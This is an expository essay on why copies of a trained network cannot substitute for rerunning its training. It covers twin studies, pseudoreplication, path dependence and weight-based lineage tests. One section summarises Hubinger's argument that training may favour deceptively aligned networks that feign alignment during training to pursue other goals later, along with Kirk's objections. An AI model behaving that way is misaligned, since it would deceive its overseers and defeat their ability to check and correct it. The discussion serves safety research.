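# Copying a trained network versus rerunning the training that produced it

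## Copied networks, retrained networks and identical twins

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. Programmers write the rules for combining the weights with an input to produce an output, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. The language models behind chat assistants are neural networks. Once training ends, anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly and run as many experiments on the copies as they like. People often compare this to having identical twins to experiment on.

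The comparison with identical twins is less useful for explaining where a disposition came from. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as refusing harmful requests. Identical twins share a genome before they develop, so researchers can use them to study development, but copies of a network share the result of training that has already happened. To learn how training produced a disposition, researchers generally have to run the training again, which costs far more than copying a file.

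### What happens in training, copying and retraining

The recipe is everything a developer chooses about training: the architecture (how the network's computations fit together), the data, the objective that training optimises, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. The recipe doesn't determine the starting weights, which come from a random number generator, or the order of the data, which usually comes from shuffling. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so the same seed gives the same starting weights and the same shuffle. A run is one execution of training, from initial weights to final weights.

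van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, offer a convenient example, because they repeated the training of some small language models and changed only the seed. At each step of a run, the program takes a batch of text and has the network predict every next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It measures the error, works out for each weight which direction of change would reduce that error, and moves all the weights slightly. A batch in these runs held 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens, and a run took 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. Along the way the program saved the weights 154 times: before the first step, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every thousandth step. Each of these saved states is a checkpoint.

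The team added nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Their software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so a new seed reorders the data and also produces slightly different sequences from the same text. Van der Wal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which repeated training with the same code, hardware, data and settings still led to large differences in final performance.

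Runs like these are pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from text. To make an assistant, developers then train the pretrained weights further in shorter stages, together called post-training, by rewarding or demonstrating the behaviour they want. A disposition to refuse might come partly from either pretraining or post-training.

Copying a network involves no training. A computer reads the stored weights and writes the same numbers somewhere else, without running any text through the network. At two bytes per weight, a network of 410 million weights takes up about 0.8 gigabytes. The copy and the original will compute the same output probabilities for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Their written answers may still differ because chat systems usually pick each token partly at random, but a single network's answers to a repeated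 question vary in the same way.

Retraining does not use the old weights. The developer follows the original recipe again, drawing new initial weights (or regenerating the old ones from their seed) and training on all the data again. The expense limits who can do this and at what scale. Van der Wal and colleagues extended a model family that goes up to 12 billion weights, but they stopped at 410 million because of the computing cost.

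### The classical twin design

Twin studies investigate why people differ in a trait by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Identical (monozygotic) twins come from one fertilised egg and share essentially all their genes, while fraternal (dizygotic) twins come from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genetic variation that makes people differ. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together in the same family. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins are, this suggests that genes contribute to differences in that trait.

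The calculation divides the variance of a trait, meaning how widely people in a population differ on it, into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share due to the added effects of genes, C the share due to environment that makes twins alike, and E everything that makes identical twins differ. Write rMZ for the correlation between identical twins and rDZ for the correlation between fraternal twins. Identical twins share all of A and all of C, so rMZ = A + C. Fraternal twins share half of A and all of C, so rDZ = A/2 + C. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves A/2, and the rest follows:

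- A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- C = 2rDZ − rMZ
- E = 1 − rMZ

These are Falconer's formulas, after the Scottish geneticist Douglas Falconer. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.8 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.5. Then A = 2(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6, C = 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and E = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Genetic differences would account for 60% of the variance between people in that population, which does not mean that genes built 60% of the trait in any one person. Raghav, Guerrero and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* that this version of the model suits cases where rMZ is no more than twice rDZ. Above that limit C would be negative, so researchers switch to a model in which genes also interact.

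The formulas assume equal environments, meaning that the shared environment contributes as much to the likeness of fraternal twins as to that of identical twins. *How to estimate heritability* (Barry, Walker and colleagues, 2022) warns that estimates of genetic influence are likely to be too high if this assumption is false. If 0.1 of the 0.8 correlation arose because parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, the corrected A would be 2(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4, a third lower than before.

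E is usually called "nonshared environment", but it includes chance in biological development and measurement error as well as events that happen to only one twin, such as an illness or a different teacher. *Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2024) reviews three decades of attempts to trace E to particular events. For mental disorders and related traits, influences that siblings do not share, including measurement error, account for at least half of the variance, but measured outside events predict only 1–2%. Plomin suspects that much of the rest is random and that a good part of it arises inside the organism.

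One component of E, measurement error, can be estimated separately with a simple method. Raghav and colleagues studied patterns of brain activity in twins whom an earlier project had scanned more than once, and estimated this error from the disagreement between two scans of the same person. Tests on copies of a network are more like those repeated scans than like a comparison of two twins, because every copy has the same developmental history.

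### Genetically identical animals raised alike

Laboratory animals allow a stricter version of the twin comparison, because experimenters can hold both genes and surroundings nearly constant. Freund and colleagues did this with mice in a 2013 study, which Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints with annotations. They put 40 inbred female mice, four weeks old, into one large, varied enclosure for three months and tracked each mouse with a radio tag and 20 antennas. They then computed each animal's "roaming entropy", which is high when a mouse spreads its time evenly over the enclosure and low when it keeps to a few spots, and added this up over four successive 24-day periods.

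Between the first period and the last, the variance of the running total grew 22-fold. Some of that growth is arithmetic, since the gaps between the totals would have grown fourfold and the variance sixteenfold even if every mouse had kept its first-period habits. A mouse's early roaming did not significantly predict how its roaming later changed, which is better evidence that individuality emerged during the experiment. By the end, the mice that explored more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation (r = 0.46, or about a fifth of the variance).

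The mice were not perfect duplicates, since inbreeding leaves a handful of genetic differences. They also lived together, so each animal was part of the others' environment, and their interactions could have amplified small early differences. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, addressed this second problem using the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. They split broods into three groups and moved the fish into separate compartments at birth, after 7 days with their siblings, or after 28 days. At seven weeks, they released each of 94 fish alone into a bare circular tank and measured how far it swam in five minutes. They tested each fish four times in total.

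Lasting differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in swimming, even among fish isolated from birth, and time spent with siblings made no detectable difference. The environments were nearly, but not exactly, identical. Water carried scent through the sponge walls between compartments, and the researchers acknowledge that slight differences in smell, temperature or food might have made the fish develop differently.

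Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) published a follow-up, *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*. They housed 26 newborn mollies in individual tanks and photographed them every three seconds during daylight for ten weeks. The fish already differed consistently on their first day, when differences between individuals accounted for 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. The differences then widened, and early behaviour predicted behaviour ten weeks later. The first-day differences point to causes before birth, although the hours between birth and transfer to the tanks could also have mattered.

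Older experiments by Klaus Gärtner suggest that differences in the womb do not explain why genetically identical animals differ, at least in mammals. Gärtner split early embryos in two and implanted the halves in surrogate mothers. According to *What makes each of us unique?*, a review of research on individuality, genes and shared environment left 70–80% of the variance in the animals' body weight unexplained. Plomin adds that identical mouse twins from such experiments were no more alike after sharing a womb than after growing in different ones. Chance in development is the natural remaining explanation, though these studies directly measure only the variation that remains after known causes are removed.

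### Where the shared history lies

In all of these studies, the individuals start from the same genome and then develop separately, so any differences between them must have arisen during development. Copies of a network share a single development, the training run, and are made after it has finished. If a thousand copies all refuse a request, they do so because they are the same network, and their agreement is no evidence of whether another run of the training recipe would have led to refusal.

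A pair of clonal fish is more like two training runs that use the same recipe with different random choices than like a network and its copy. Even this comparison is loose, because a genome carries information accumulated through evolution, whereas random initial weights carry no information about the world. Biologists also can't replay an animal's experience as exactly as a computer can replay a data set.

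Some cases fall between a copy and an entirely new run. A fork is two or more copies of one checkpoint that developers then train separately. A rerun runs the same recipe again from the start, normally with a new seed. A same-seed rerun also repeats the initial weights and the data order. The table ranks the cases by how much history two networks share.

| Pair of networks | What they share | Where differences can enter |
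|---|---|---|
| Original and copy | The entire run and the final weights | Nowhere in the weights |
| Two branches of a fork | One run, up to the checkpoint | Training after the checkpoint |
| Original and same-seed rerun | Recipe, initial weights and data order | Hardware and numerical noise |
| Original and new-seed rerun | Recipe | Initial weights, data order and noise |
| Original and network from a new recipe | The parts of the recipe left unchanged | The changed parts, noise and usually the seed |

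The ranking is based on history and does not predict how alike two networks will turn out. Branches that separate early and then train on very different data may end up less alike than an original and its same-seed rerun. Only experiments can show how much small differences during training change the final network's behaviour, a property known as path dependence.

A same-seed rerun sometimes reproduces the original network exactly, but not always. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last digits. If engineers remove every such source of variation, each step of the rerun matches the same step of the original run, and the final weights are identical. A perfectly deterministic same-seed rerun therefore produces a copy, but takes as much computation as the original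 training. It can confirm that the records of the original run are complete, but it reveals no more than a copy would about what other runs would have produced. A rerun with some remaining variation does provide information about other runs, and researchers have measured how much such reruns differ in their refusals.

Copies are still useful for experiments. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose count the ease of experimenting on AI among their reasons for optimism. They argue, in a passage quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), that researchers can run large numbers of experiments to find the most effective interventions and can reset the AI's "memories" each time. They say this makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and stops the AI from adapting to the experimenters, which psychologists cannot achieve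 with people. This is a real advantage, because a network with restored weights and an empty conversation retains nothing from earlier experiments, whereas a person would remember them.

Byrnes accepts the point for today's language models, but he expects the most powerful future systems to be different. He doesn't accept it for systems that keep learning as they operate, because such a system changes as soon as it does anything, so earlier experiments may no longer describe it. Belrose replied in the comments under Byrnes's post that researchers can let the system learn for a while in different environments as part of their experiments, and can roll it back to an earlier state. In the same comments, Sam Marks disputed other parts of the essay but agreed that networks are better than humans for studying which methods of shaping behaviour work.

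The passage from Pope and Belrose is about the effects of interventions on an AI that already exists, and a reset is the right tool for studying them. A reset restores a saved state, including everything training had put into the weights by then, so every experiment that starts from it shares the same training history.

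## What one training run can show, however often its weights are copied

A little notation makes it clear what experiments on copies can vary. Let R stand for the recipe, s for the seed and e for the numerical noise in one particular run. Training turns these into the final weights, w, and the weights determine the disposition, d:

w = T(R, s, e)

d = D(w)

T is the whole training process. D is a measuring procedure, such as giving the network a fixed set of harmful requests and recording the share it refuses. Anyone with a copy can apply D as often as they like, change the requests, or alter w and apply D again. But every copy comes from the same R, s and e.

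### Originating and sustaining causes

Researchers with copies of a network can change a prompt and compare the answers. They can switch off part of the network to find out what depended on it, which is called ablation. They can also train a copy further, perhaps on a few hundred examples of compliance with harmful requests, and measure how fast the refusals disappear. An untouched copy serves as the control. Because the two copies started out identical, any difference between them beyond the randomness of sampling must come from the intervention.

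Experiments like these find sustaining causes, which keep a disposition in place in the finished network. Originating causes produced the disposition during training. A feature of the recipe R is an originating cause if training with a recipe R′ that lacks the feature would have led to a different disposition. In the notation above, this means that D(T(R′, s, e)) would differ from D(T(R, s, e)), and copies supply only the latter.

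Suppose a network stops refusing harmful requests when researchers ablate one internal component. The refusals depend on that component, but it could have formed in several ways. The developers might have demonstrated refusals in post-training, or rewarded them. Or the component might have formed during pretraining, from text in which people turn down requests, and post-training only strengthened its influence. If all these histories produce the same component, the ablation gives the same result after each of them, so it can't show which one occurred. Further training has a similar limit. If 200 examples are enough to remove the refusals, researchers learn how easily the refusals can be undone in this network, but little about how much training it took to create them.

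Training a finished network further takes less compute than retraining it from scratch, but König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that it may measure a different effect. They give an example from privacy research. To find out whether a network will leak private text, researchers often train a finished network on that text for several passes, whereas pretraining typically goes through a document once. Repeated passes increase leakage, and one-pass pretraining usually leaves little trace of documents that came early. Further training therefore tends to overestimate how much a network would leak if the same text had been in its pretraining data.

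Experiments on copies can still correct some mistakes about where a behavior comes from. For example, a model's refusals might stop when an experimenter removes the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. In that case, the weights do not produce the refusals by themselves, and an explanation that mentions only training is incomplete.

### Ten thousand answers, one observation

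Altman and Krzywinski (2015), in *Sources of Variation*, describe an imaginary experiment that closely resembles one on copies of a trained network. A biologist grows a culture from a single mouse cell under such tight control that every portion responds identically, and measures it with an instrument that has no detectable error. One portion is then enough to find the effect of a drug, because only the drug can explain a difference between the measurements before and after treatment.

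This experiment has perfect internal validity, since the measured effect is the drug's effect. It has no external validity, because the result concerns one cell from one mouse and the biologist cannot tell how much other cells and mice vary. Testing a second portion of the culture would give the same answer, and the biologist would learn nothing more about other mice. Altman and Krzywinski conclude that an experiment supports general statements only across the factors the experimenter varied.

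Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one thing as if they were independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets crossing a network in a single run, then computes an error margin as though the run were a million experiments rather than one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research on language models, lists the equivalent mistake of treating 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants, which makes the confidence interval far too narrow.

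Ten thousand answers from one network are ten thousand observations of that network but only one observation of its training recipe. A company that wants to know how often its chat assistant refuses harmful requests is asking about one set of weights, so more answers will give it a better estimate. It would be a mistake to use the same answers to support a claim about the recipe, such as that a certain kind of data makes networks refuse.

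Blainey, Krzywinski and Altman (2014), in *Replication*, simulated how much information is lost when measurements come from fewer animals. In their simulated mice, the activity of a gene had a variance of 1 between animals, 2 between cells of the same animal and 0.5 between measurements of the same cell. They always took 48 measurements. These were equivalent to 48 independent measurements when spread over 48 animals, 25 when taken from four cells in each of 12 animals, and about two when all 48 cells came from one animal. The measurements from that one animal had a variance of about 2.5, when the true total was 3.5, and the missing variance between animals could not be detected from those measurements alone.

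Krishnamachari advises researchers to reduce each independent run to one number and calculate the error margin from those numbers, using at least ten seeds where possible. Developers of the largest language models can't do this because, as König and colleagues point out, they can train a model only once at that scale.

A single run can help answer one kind of question about origins. König and colleagues describe studies in which the suspected cause comes in many small pieces, each with its own outcome. For example, to learn how training on a document affects a network's memory of it, researchers can add a random half of a set of documents to the training data and then compare how well the network predicts the two halves. Each document is a unit, so one run contains thousands of units. The method assumes that training on one document doesn't affect the outcome for another, which is doubtful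 when all of them change the same weights.

Broad dispositions do not divide up like this. A network has one general tendency to refuse harmful requests, so it has no untreated half to serve as a comparison.

### How far one result limits the possibilities

In the simplest case, each run of a recipe either produces a disposition or doesn't. Let p be the share of possible seeds that would produce it. Suppose a developer trains one network and finds the disposition. Which values of p are consistent with this result?

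An exact 95% confidence interval for p, the probability that a training run produces the disposition, excludes values so low or so high that a result at least as extreme would have had a probability below 2.5%. If all n runs show the disposition, the probability of that result is pⁿ, so the lower limit is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.025. The upper limit is 100%. For one run out of one, the lower limit is 2.5%, so the result is compatible with a disposition that arises in one run out of forty and with one that arises every time.

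If five out of five training runs show the same result, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval rises to 48%. With ten out of ten it rises to 69%, and it takes 36 out of 36 to exceed 90%. A single exception matters a good deal when there are few runs, since four out of five gives an interval from 28% to 99.5%. Copying a network doesn't change the interval, because it is still only one training run.

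The same calculation gives an upper limit when a disposition does not appear. If a developer trains one network and finds no deception using perfectly reliable tests, the recipe could still produce deceptive networks in up to 97.5% of runs. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the run for its result, so the interval for one out of one does not apply if the developer trained six networks and kept the best behaved.

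One run is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. If a developer says that a training recipe cannot produce a network that lies about its work, one such network from that recipe shows that it can.

### Chance at several stages

Many dispositions are matters of degree, and a researcher may want to know the average score that a recipe leads to. A score can vary for several reasons: pretraining runs differ, post-training the same pretrained network twice gives different results, and answers vary from one sample to the next. Suppose there are n pretraining runs, m post-trainings of each, and k sampled answers from each resulting network. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, follows from

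SE² = s_run²/n + s_post²/(nm) + s_sample²/(nmk)

where the three values of s are the standard deviations that each stage contributes. Altman and Krzywinski give the same formula for mice, cells and measurements. The rule behind it is to divide the variance from each source by the number of times the experiment has sampled that source independently. Post-training one network a hundred times samples post-training a hundred times but pretraining only once.

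The table uses invented standard deviations of 3 for pretraining, 2 for post-training and 1 for sampling.

| Design | n | m | k | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.74 |
| One network, 10,000 answers | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.61 |
| One pretraining run, 100 post-trainings | 1 | 100 | 1 | 3.01 |
| Four pretraining runs, one post-training of each | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.87 |
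| Four pretraining runs, five post-trainings of each | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.58 |

Four answers from four separately trained networks give a better estimate than 10,000 answers from one. Treating those 10,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which is about 360 times too small.

If the spread between pretraining runs, s_run, were only 0.3, post-training a single run a hundred times would bring the standard error down to 0.37, and there would be little reason to do more pretraining. Researchers have to measure s_run to know whether more pretraining is worthwhile, and they can't measure it with one run.

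*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) gives a real example of variation at the second stage. Researchers trained a model to answer in a particular style, using three different seeds, and checked whether this also made its answers more stereotyped. The rate of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. Testing the same weights twice in one session moved the figure by only 0.013 points. A team with only the first network could have repeated its test many times and kept getting an effect about twice as large as the other two seeds gave.

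### Path dependence

The more training runs differ from one another, the more a single run can mislead. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post by the AI alignment researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, discusses this variation. Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead training to one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Hebbar and Hubinger describe what would follow if path dependence, which they define as sensitivity to the details of training, were very high or very low.

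| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A rerun with a new seed | May behave quite differently, especially on unfamiliar inputs | Ends up much the same |
| Circuits (working parts) that form early | Survive and shape what forms later | Often give way to new ones |
| Inspecting the network midway | Is a good guide to the finished network | May mislead, because late training can change a great deal |
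| Intervening early | Can have lasting effects | Tends to wash out |
| Predicting the result | Requires following the order in which things are learned | Requires only a general rule, such as a preference for simple solutions |

If early circuits vary by chance and persist, two runs may solve the training task equally well in different ways and behave differently on inputs that neither was trained on. The early differences disappear if late training replaces those circuits with a better solution that every run eventually reaches.

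The table groups properties that may not belong together. Hebbar and Hubinger expect them to be correlated but say they have no proof. They distinguish consistency between runs from consistency over time. A training process might have both, so that either another run or a half-trained checkpoint would predict the final network. They leave open whether more of one generally means less of the other.

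They also ask whether runs that differ fall into a few clusters or spread along a continuum. The answer affects which of the earlier calculations is appropriate. If every network refuses either nearly all harmful requests or hardly any, it makes sense to count runs and use the exact interval. If refusal rates are spread evenly, the standard error of the average is more informative.

How much can be learned about a rerun from one training run depends on path dependence. Suppose a disposition seems 50% likely to arise. With no path dependence, the recipe determines the outcome, so either every run produces the disposition or none does. An observer who knew this and saw the disposition in one network could be certain that a rerun would show it too. With extreme path dependence, each run is like a separate coin toss, so an observer who knew this would still put the chance at 50% after seeing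 the disposition once.

One network can't show whether the training recipe decides the disposition or each run is a coin toss, because it was equally likely to show the disposition on either view. Further runs can distinguish these views, since five runs will always agree if the recipe decides, but only one time in sixteen if each is a coin toss. Someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely should be about 94% confident that the recipe decides after seeing five runs agree. Real training processes will usually lie somewhere in between, but it still takes several runs to find out how far to generalise from one.

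In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger reviewed the evidence available in 2022, which was mixed. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained BERT, an early language model, on the same data. The resulting versions performed alike on some tests and very differently on others. He added that identical set-ups in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

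As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cited grokking, in which a small network does badly at an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on an exact method, apparently regardless of what it was doing before. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that training reaches a given solution about as often as one would find it by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought high path dependence was also plausible.

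In the comments on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Robert Kirk questioned whether a single answer holds for all of machine learning, and thought it more likely that some training processes are highly path dependent and others are not. He also noted that low path dependence is harder to establish, because it requires showing that two networks with different weights behave alike on practically all inputs. One clear difference is enough to show the opposite. Kirk seems right, so evidence from one recipe or behaviour should not be applied to another without a check. Measurements on language models support this, since reruns agree closely on some things and differ on others.

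### The argument about deceptive alignment

In a talk, Hubinger uses path dependence to argue about deceptive alignment, which would be especially hard to detect. A deceptively aligned network behaves well in training because it is trying to look aligned, so that it can pursue some other goal later. Its behaviour in training would match that of a network that really had the intended goal, so training rewards both equally, and which one a developer gets depends on inductive biases. Hubinger considers high and low path dependence separately and concludes that training favours deception in both cases.

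For high path dependence, Hubinger compares the routes training might take to each kind of network. Early in training, a network picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, a system trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to go to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Training could in principle perfect such substitutes before the network learns that it is in training, but Hubinger thinks this unlikely, because the network's knowledge of the world will be improving at the same time. Sooner or later, that knowledge will represent what the trainers want more accurately than the network's own goals do.

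Training can then close the gap by tying the network's goals to that knowledge. Hubinger expects this to take a long series of corrections, because there are many slightly wrong ways to specify what the trainers want. Training can instead leave the rough goals as they are and make them long-term. A network whose goal is to collect coins indefinitely, and which understands its situation, has a reason to do whatever training rewards for now. Hubinger thinks this takes fewer steps and improves performance immediately.

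If path dependence is low, the route training takes doesn't affect the result, so Hubinger asks which kind of network is simplest to specify and which is fastest to run. An aligned network has to contain the trainers' goal, or an accurate reference to it, and that goal may be complicated, whereas a deceptive network can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. The deceptive network is slower because it has to work out that acting aligned serves its goal. But Hubinger argues that a strong bias towards speed makes networks generalise badly, so developers are unlikely to impose one.

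In the comments under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Kirk objected to both halves of the argument. A goal can't become long-term unless the network can already plan over long periods, so the supposedly short route may depend on abilities that take a while to develop. A deceptive network also needs an accurate representation of what its trainers want in order to appear aligned. If that representation is there anyway, an aligned network can refer to it with little added complexity, and the deceptive network loses most of its advantage in simplicity.

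The second objection seems to me more damaging, but no experiment in the talk settles the matter. Hubinger offers plausible accounts of what training would favour, which he himself calls simplified. When a reader asked for numbers, he guessed that scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely would eventually produce deceptive alignment with a probability of about 90%, compared with 70% for language modelling, and asked people not to take the figures too seriously.

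The distinction is useful whatever one thinks of the conclusion, because it changes what a developer should do after finding a deceptive network. If path dependence is low, training again with a new seed will probably produce another deceptive network, so the developer needs a different training recipe. If it is high, a new seed might produce an honest network, and inspecting each run early might show which kind is developing. Examining copies of the deceptive network could reveal how the deception works without settling which response is right. Hubinger similarly argues that once researchers understand the inside of a network, the next step is to understand how training produced it.

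### Changing the seed and changing the cause

Another exchange under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* shows that agreement between seeds is weaker evidence against path dependence than it looks. One commenter was ready to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, since results replicate so well. Another offered to take the bet and described a small network that learns to separate two classes of points. Ordinary training gives one boundary between the classes, but adding a penalty on the size of the weights for the first 100 or so steps gives a different one, which was still there after at least 5,000 more steps without the penalty.

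The general argument behind the demonstration is that nearly every random seed may lead to one result while a small change to the training recipe leads to another. Suppose that all but one in a quadrillion seeds lead to the same final behaviour. Nobody would find the exception by trying new seeds. But one in a quadrillion corresponds to only about 50 bits, or 50 successive choices between two equally likely options, and a simple deliberate change to training can easily have that much influence.

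The first commenter replied that they agreed about the facts but differed over the term. He or she would not call the process path dependent if the path makes no difference across the random starts that training actually uses. The definition in the post is broad enough for both uses, and Hebbar and Hubinger list variation between seeds and sensitivity to small changes in the set-up as separate properties. A toy network is enough to show that one property can occur without the other, but not how often this happens in language models.

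In the notation from the start, new seeds vary s and e while R stays fixed. If ten reruns out of ten produce a network that refuses harmful requests, the recipe reliably leads to refusal. The result doesn't identify which part of the recipe is responsible, because all ten networks had the same data, objective and architecture. It also doesn't show that refusal would be difficult to prevent. Testing whether a particular set of examples caused the refusal requires training without those examples.

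König and colleagues define the effect of a change to a training recipe as the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, and they treat this comparison as the ideal experiment. One run with the change and one without give a poor estimate of that difference. If half of all runs produce a model that refuses, whatever the data, there is a one in four chance that the original model will refuse and the altered one will not, which would look like the expected effect. With five runs of each recipe, the chance that all five original models refuse and none of the altered ones do is 1 in 1,024.

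*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), a study of language models trained on false statements, combines the two kinds of comparison. In one set of experiments, two networks have the same seed, order of examples and sentence templates, but different training content. A third network is trained on the same text as the first, with an independent seed. The difference between the first and third networks indicates how much chance alone can do, and the researchers compare the effect of the content with that difference. They repeat the whole arrangement three times and count those repetitions, rather than the many tests they run on each network, as their independent replications.

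## What the finished weights reveal about their own training

The finished weights contain evidence about the training that produced them, although experiments on copies can't show what a different recipe or seed would have produced. Researchers can use the weights to work out which older network a new one came from, the order of its training data, and sometimes what that data was about. In the notation w = T(R, s, e), they start from w and try to recover facts about R and s.

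Public records often omit these facts. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing networks, reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights, have no documented parentage.

### Testing for a common ancestor

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) try to reject the null hypothesis that two networks began from independently drawn initial weights. Two networks count as independent if their initial weights came from different seeds, even if developers trained both on the same data or trained one to imitate the other's outputs (distillation). They count as dependent if one is a fine-tuned version of the other, made by training the other's weights further on new data, or if both descend from the same older network.

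The test relies on the hidden units in a layer having no natural order. A hidden unit is one of the calculations that a layer performs in parallel, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping two units along with all their weights doesn't change the network's outputs. Because the initial weights are random, every order is equally likely at the start. Ordinary training treats all units alike, so swapping two of them before training has the same effect as swapping them afterwards. Training was therefore just as likely to produce any reordered version of the finished network as the actual one.

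To get a p-value for networks A and B, Zhu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again, 99 times in all.
3. Count how many of the 100 versions of A, including the original, are at least as similar to B as the original is, and divide by 100.

If A and B are independent, the original order is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so a p-value of 0.01 turns up one time in a hundred. If A is a fine-tuned version of B, each unit in A still resembles the unit in the same position in B. Shuffling destroys this resemblance, because even ten units have 3.6 million possible orders and real layers have thousands of units. The original order therefore ranks first, and the p-value is 0.01, the lowest that 99 shuffles allow.

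Zhu and colleagues use a shortcut that gives much smaller p-values. They pair each unit in A with a similar unit in B, choosing the pairing that maximizes total similarity, then compute the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. The correlation is near zero for independent networks, because the pairing is a random shuffle, and near 1 for a network and its descendant, because most units pair with their own counterparts.

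The shuffled versions of A are an odd exception to the rule that copies can't stand in for reruns. They are other networks that the random initial weights could have led to, and making them takes almost no compute. But they differ only in the order of their units and behave identically, so they can't be used to estimate how much refusals would vary from run to run.

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs gave extremely small p-values. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2's weights on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. Llama 2 and the first Llama, which Meta trained separately, gave a p-value of 0.60 with the shortcut.

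The team also trained a network of 7 billion weights and reran the training with a new seed, using the same data set but different initial weights and a different data order. They applied four versions of the test at each of four checkpoints. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. The test therefore detects a shared starting point, and it may find no relationship between two networks trained with the same recipe from beginning to end.

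Comparing outputs is a less reliable way to establish ancestry. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. Distillation causes the opposite problem, because a distilled network behaves like its teacher without inheriting any of its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tested a comparison of weights on small language models. The method multiplies together the incoming and outgoing weights of each block of layers, subtracts a component that all trained networks of this type share, and compares what is left. The resulting score perfectly separated 21 pairs of ancestor and descendant from 24 unrelated pairs, three of which were distilled students and their teachers. A network could therefore have learned its refusals by imitating another network, and a correct lineage test would find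 no connection between them.

Someone who wants to hide a network's origin can defeat the simple test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this case, which uses layers where each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. They match the units of the two networks twice, once with each set, and check whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs of networks were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be.

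### Telling parent from child

A low p-value shows that two networks are related, but not whether one is the parent of the other or both descend from a common parent. Measures of similarity between two networks are usually the same in both directions, so they can't be used to tell which came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this by adding a third network, called a witness, from the same family.

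Suppose two teams fine-tune the same parent network on different data, producing two children. Each network's weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Fine-tuning moves the first child away from the parent by u and the second by v. These moves usually have little in common, so the children lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the parent. From the first child, the parent lies in the direction −u and the second child in the direction v − u. Both directions include −u, so the angle between them is smaller than the angle at the parent.

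Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between u and v, and let λ be the length of u divided by the length of v. Then:

cosine measured from the parent = ρ

cosine measured from the first child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

If the moves are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is 0 from the parent (90 degrees) and 0.71 from the child (45 degrees). Li and colleagues therefore pick the network that gives the lower cosine as the parent. On 176 language models in 16 families, 95.3% of these choices matched the publicly declared family trees.

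The rule fails when ρ is greater than λ/2, which can happen if the witness has moved much farther than the child. If it moved ten times as far, λ is 0.1, and even a ρ of 0.1 gives the wrong answer.

### The order of the training data

The order of a network's training data also leaves a trace. Language models tend to predict a training example better the later it appeared in training, because each update partly overwrites the effects of earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether a suspect network descends from a particular training run. If it doesn't (the null hypothesis), the order of the examples in that run should be unrelated to how well the suspect predicts them, because developers normally shuffle their data at random.

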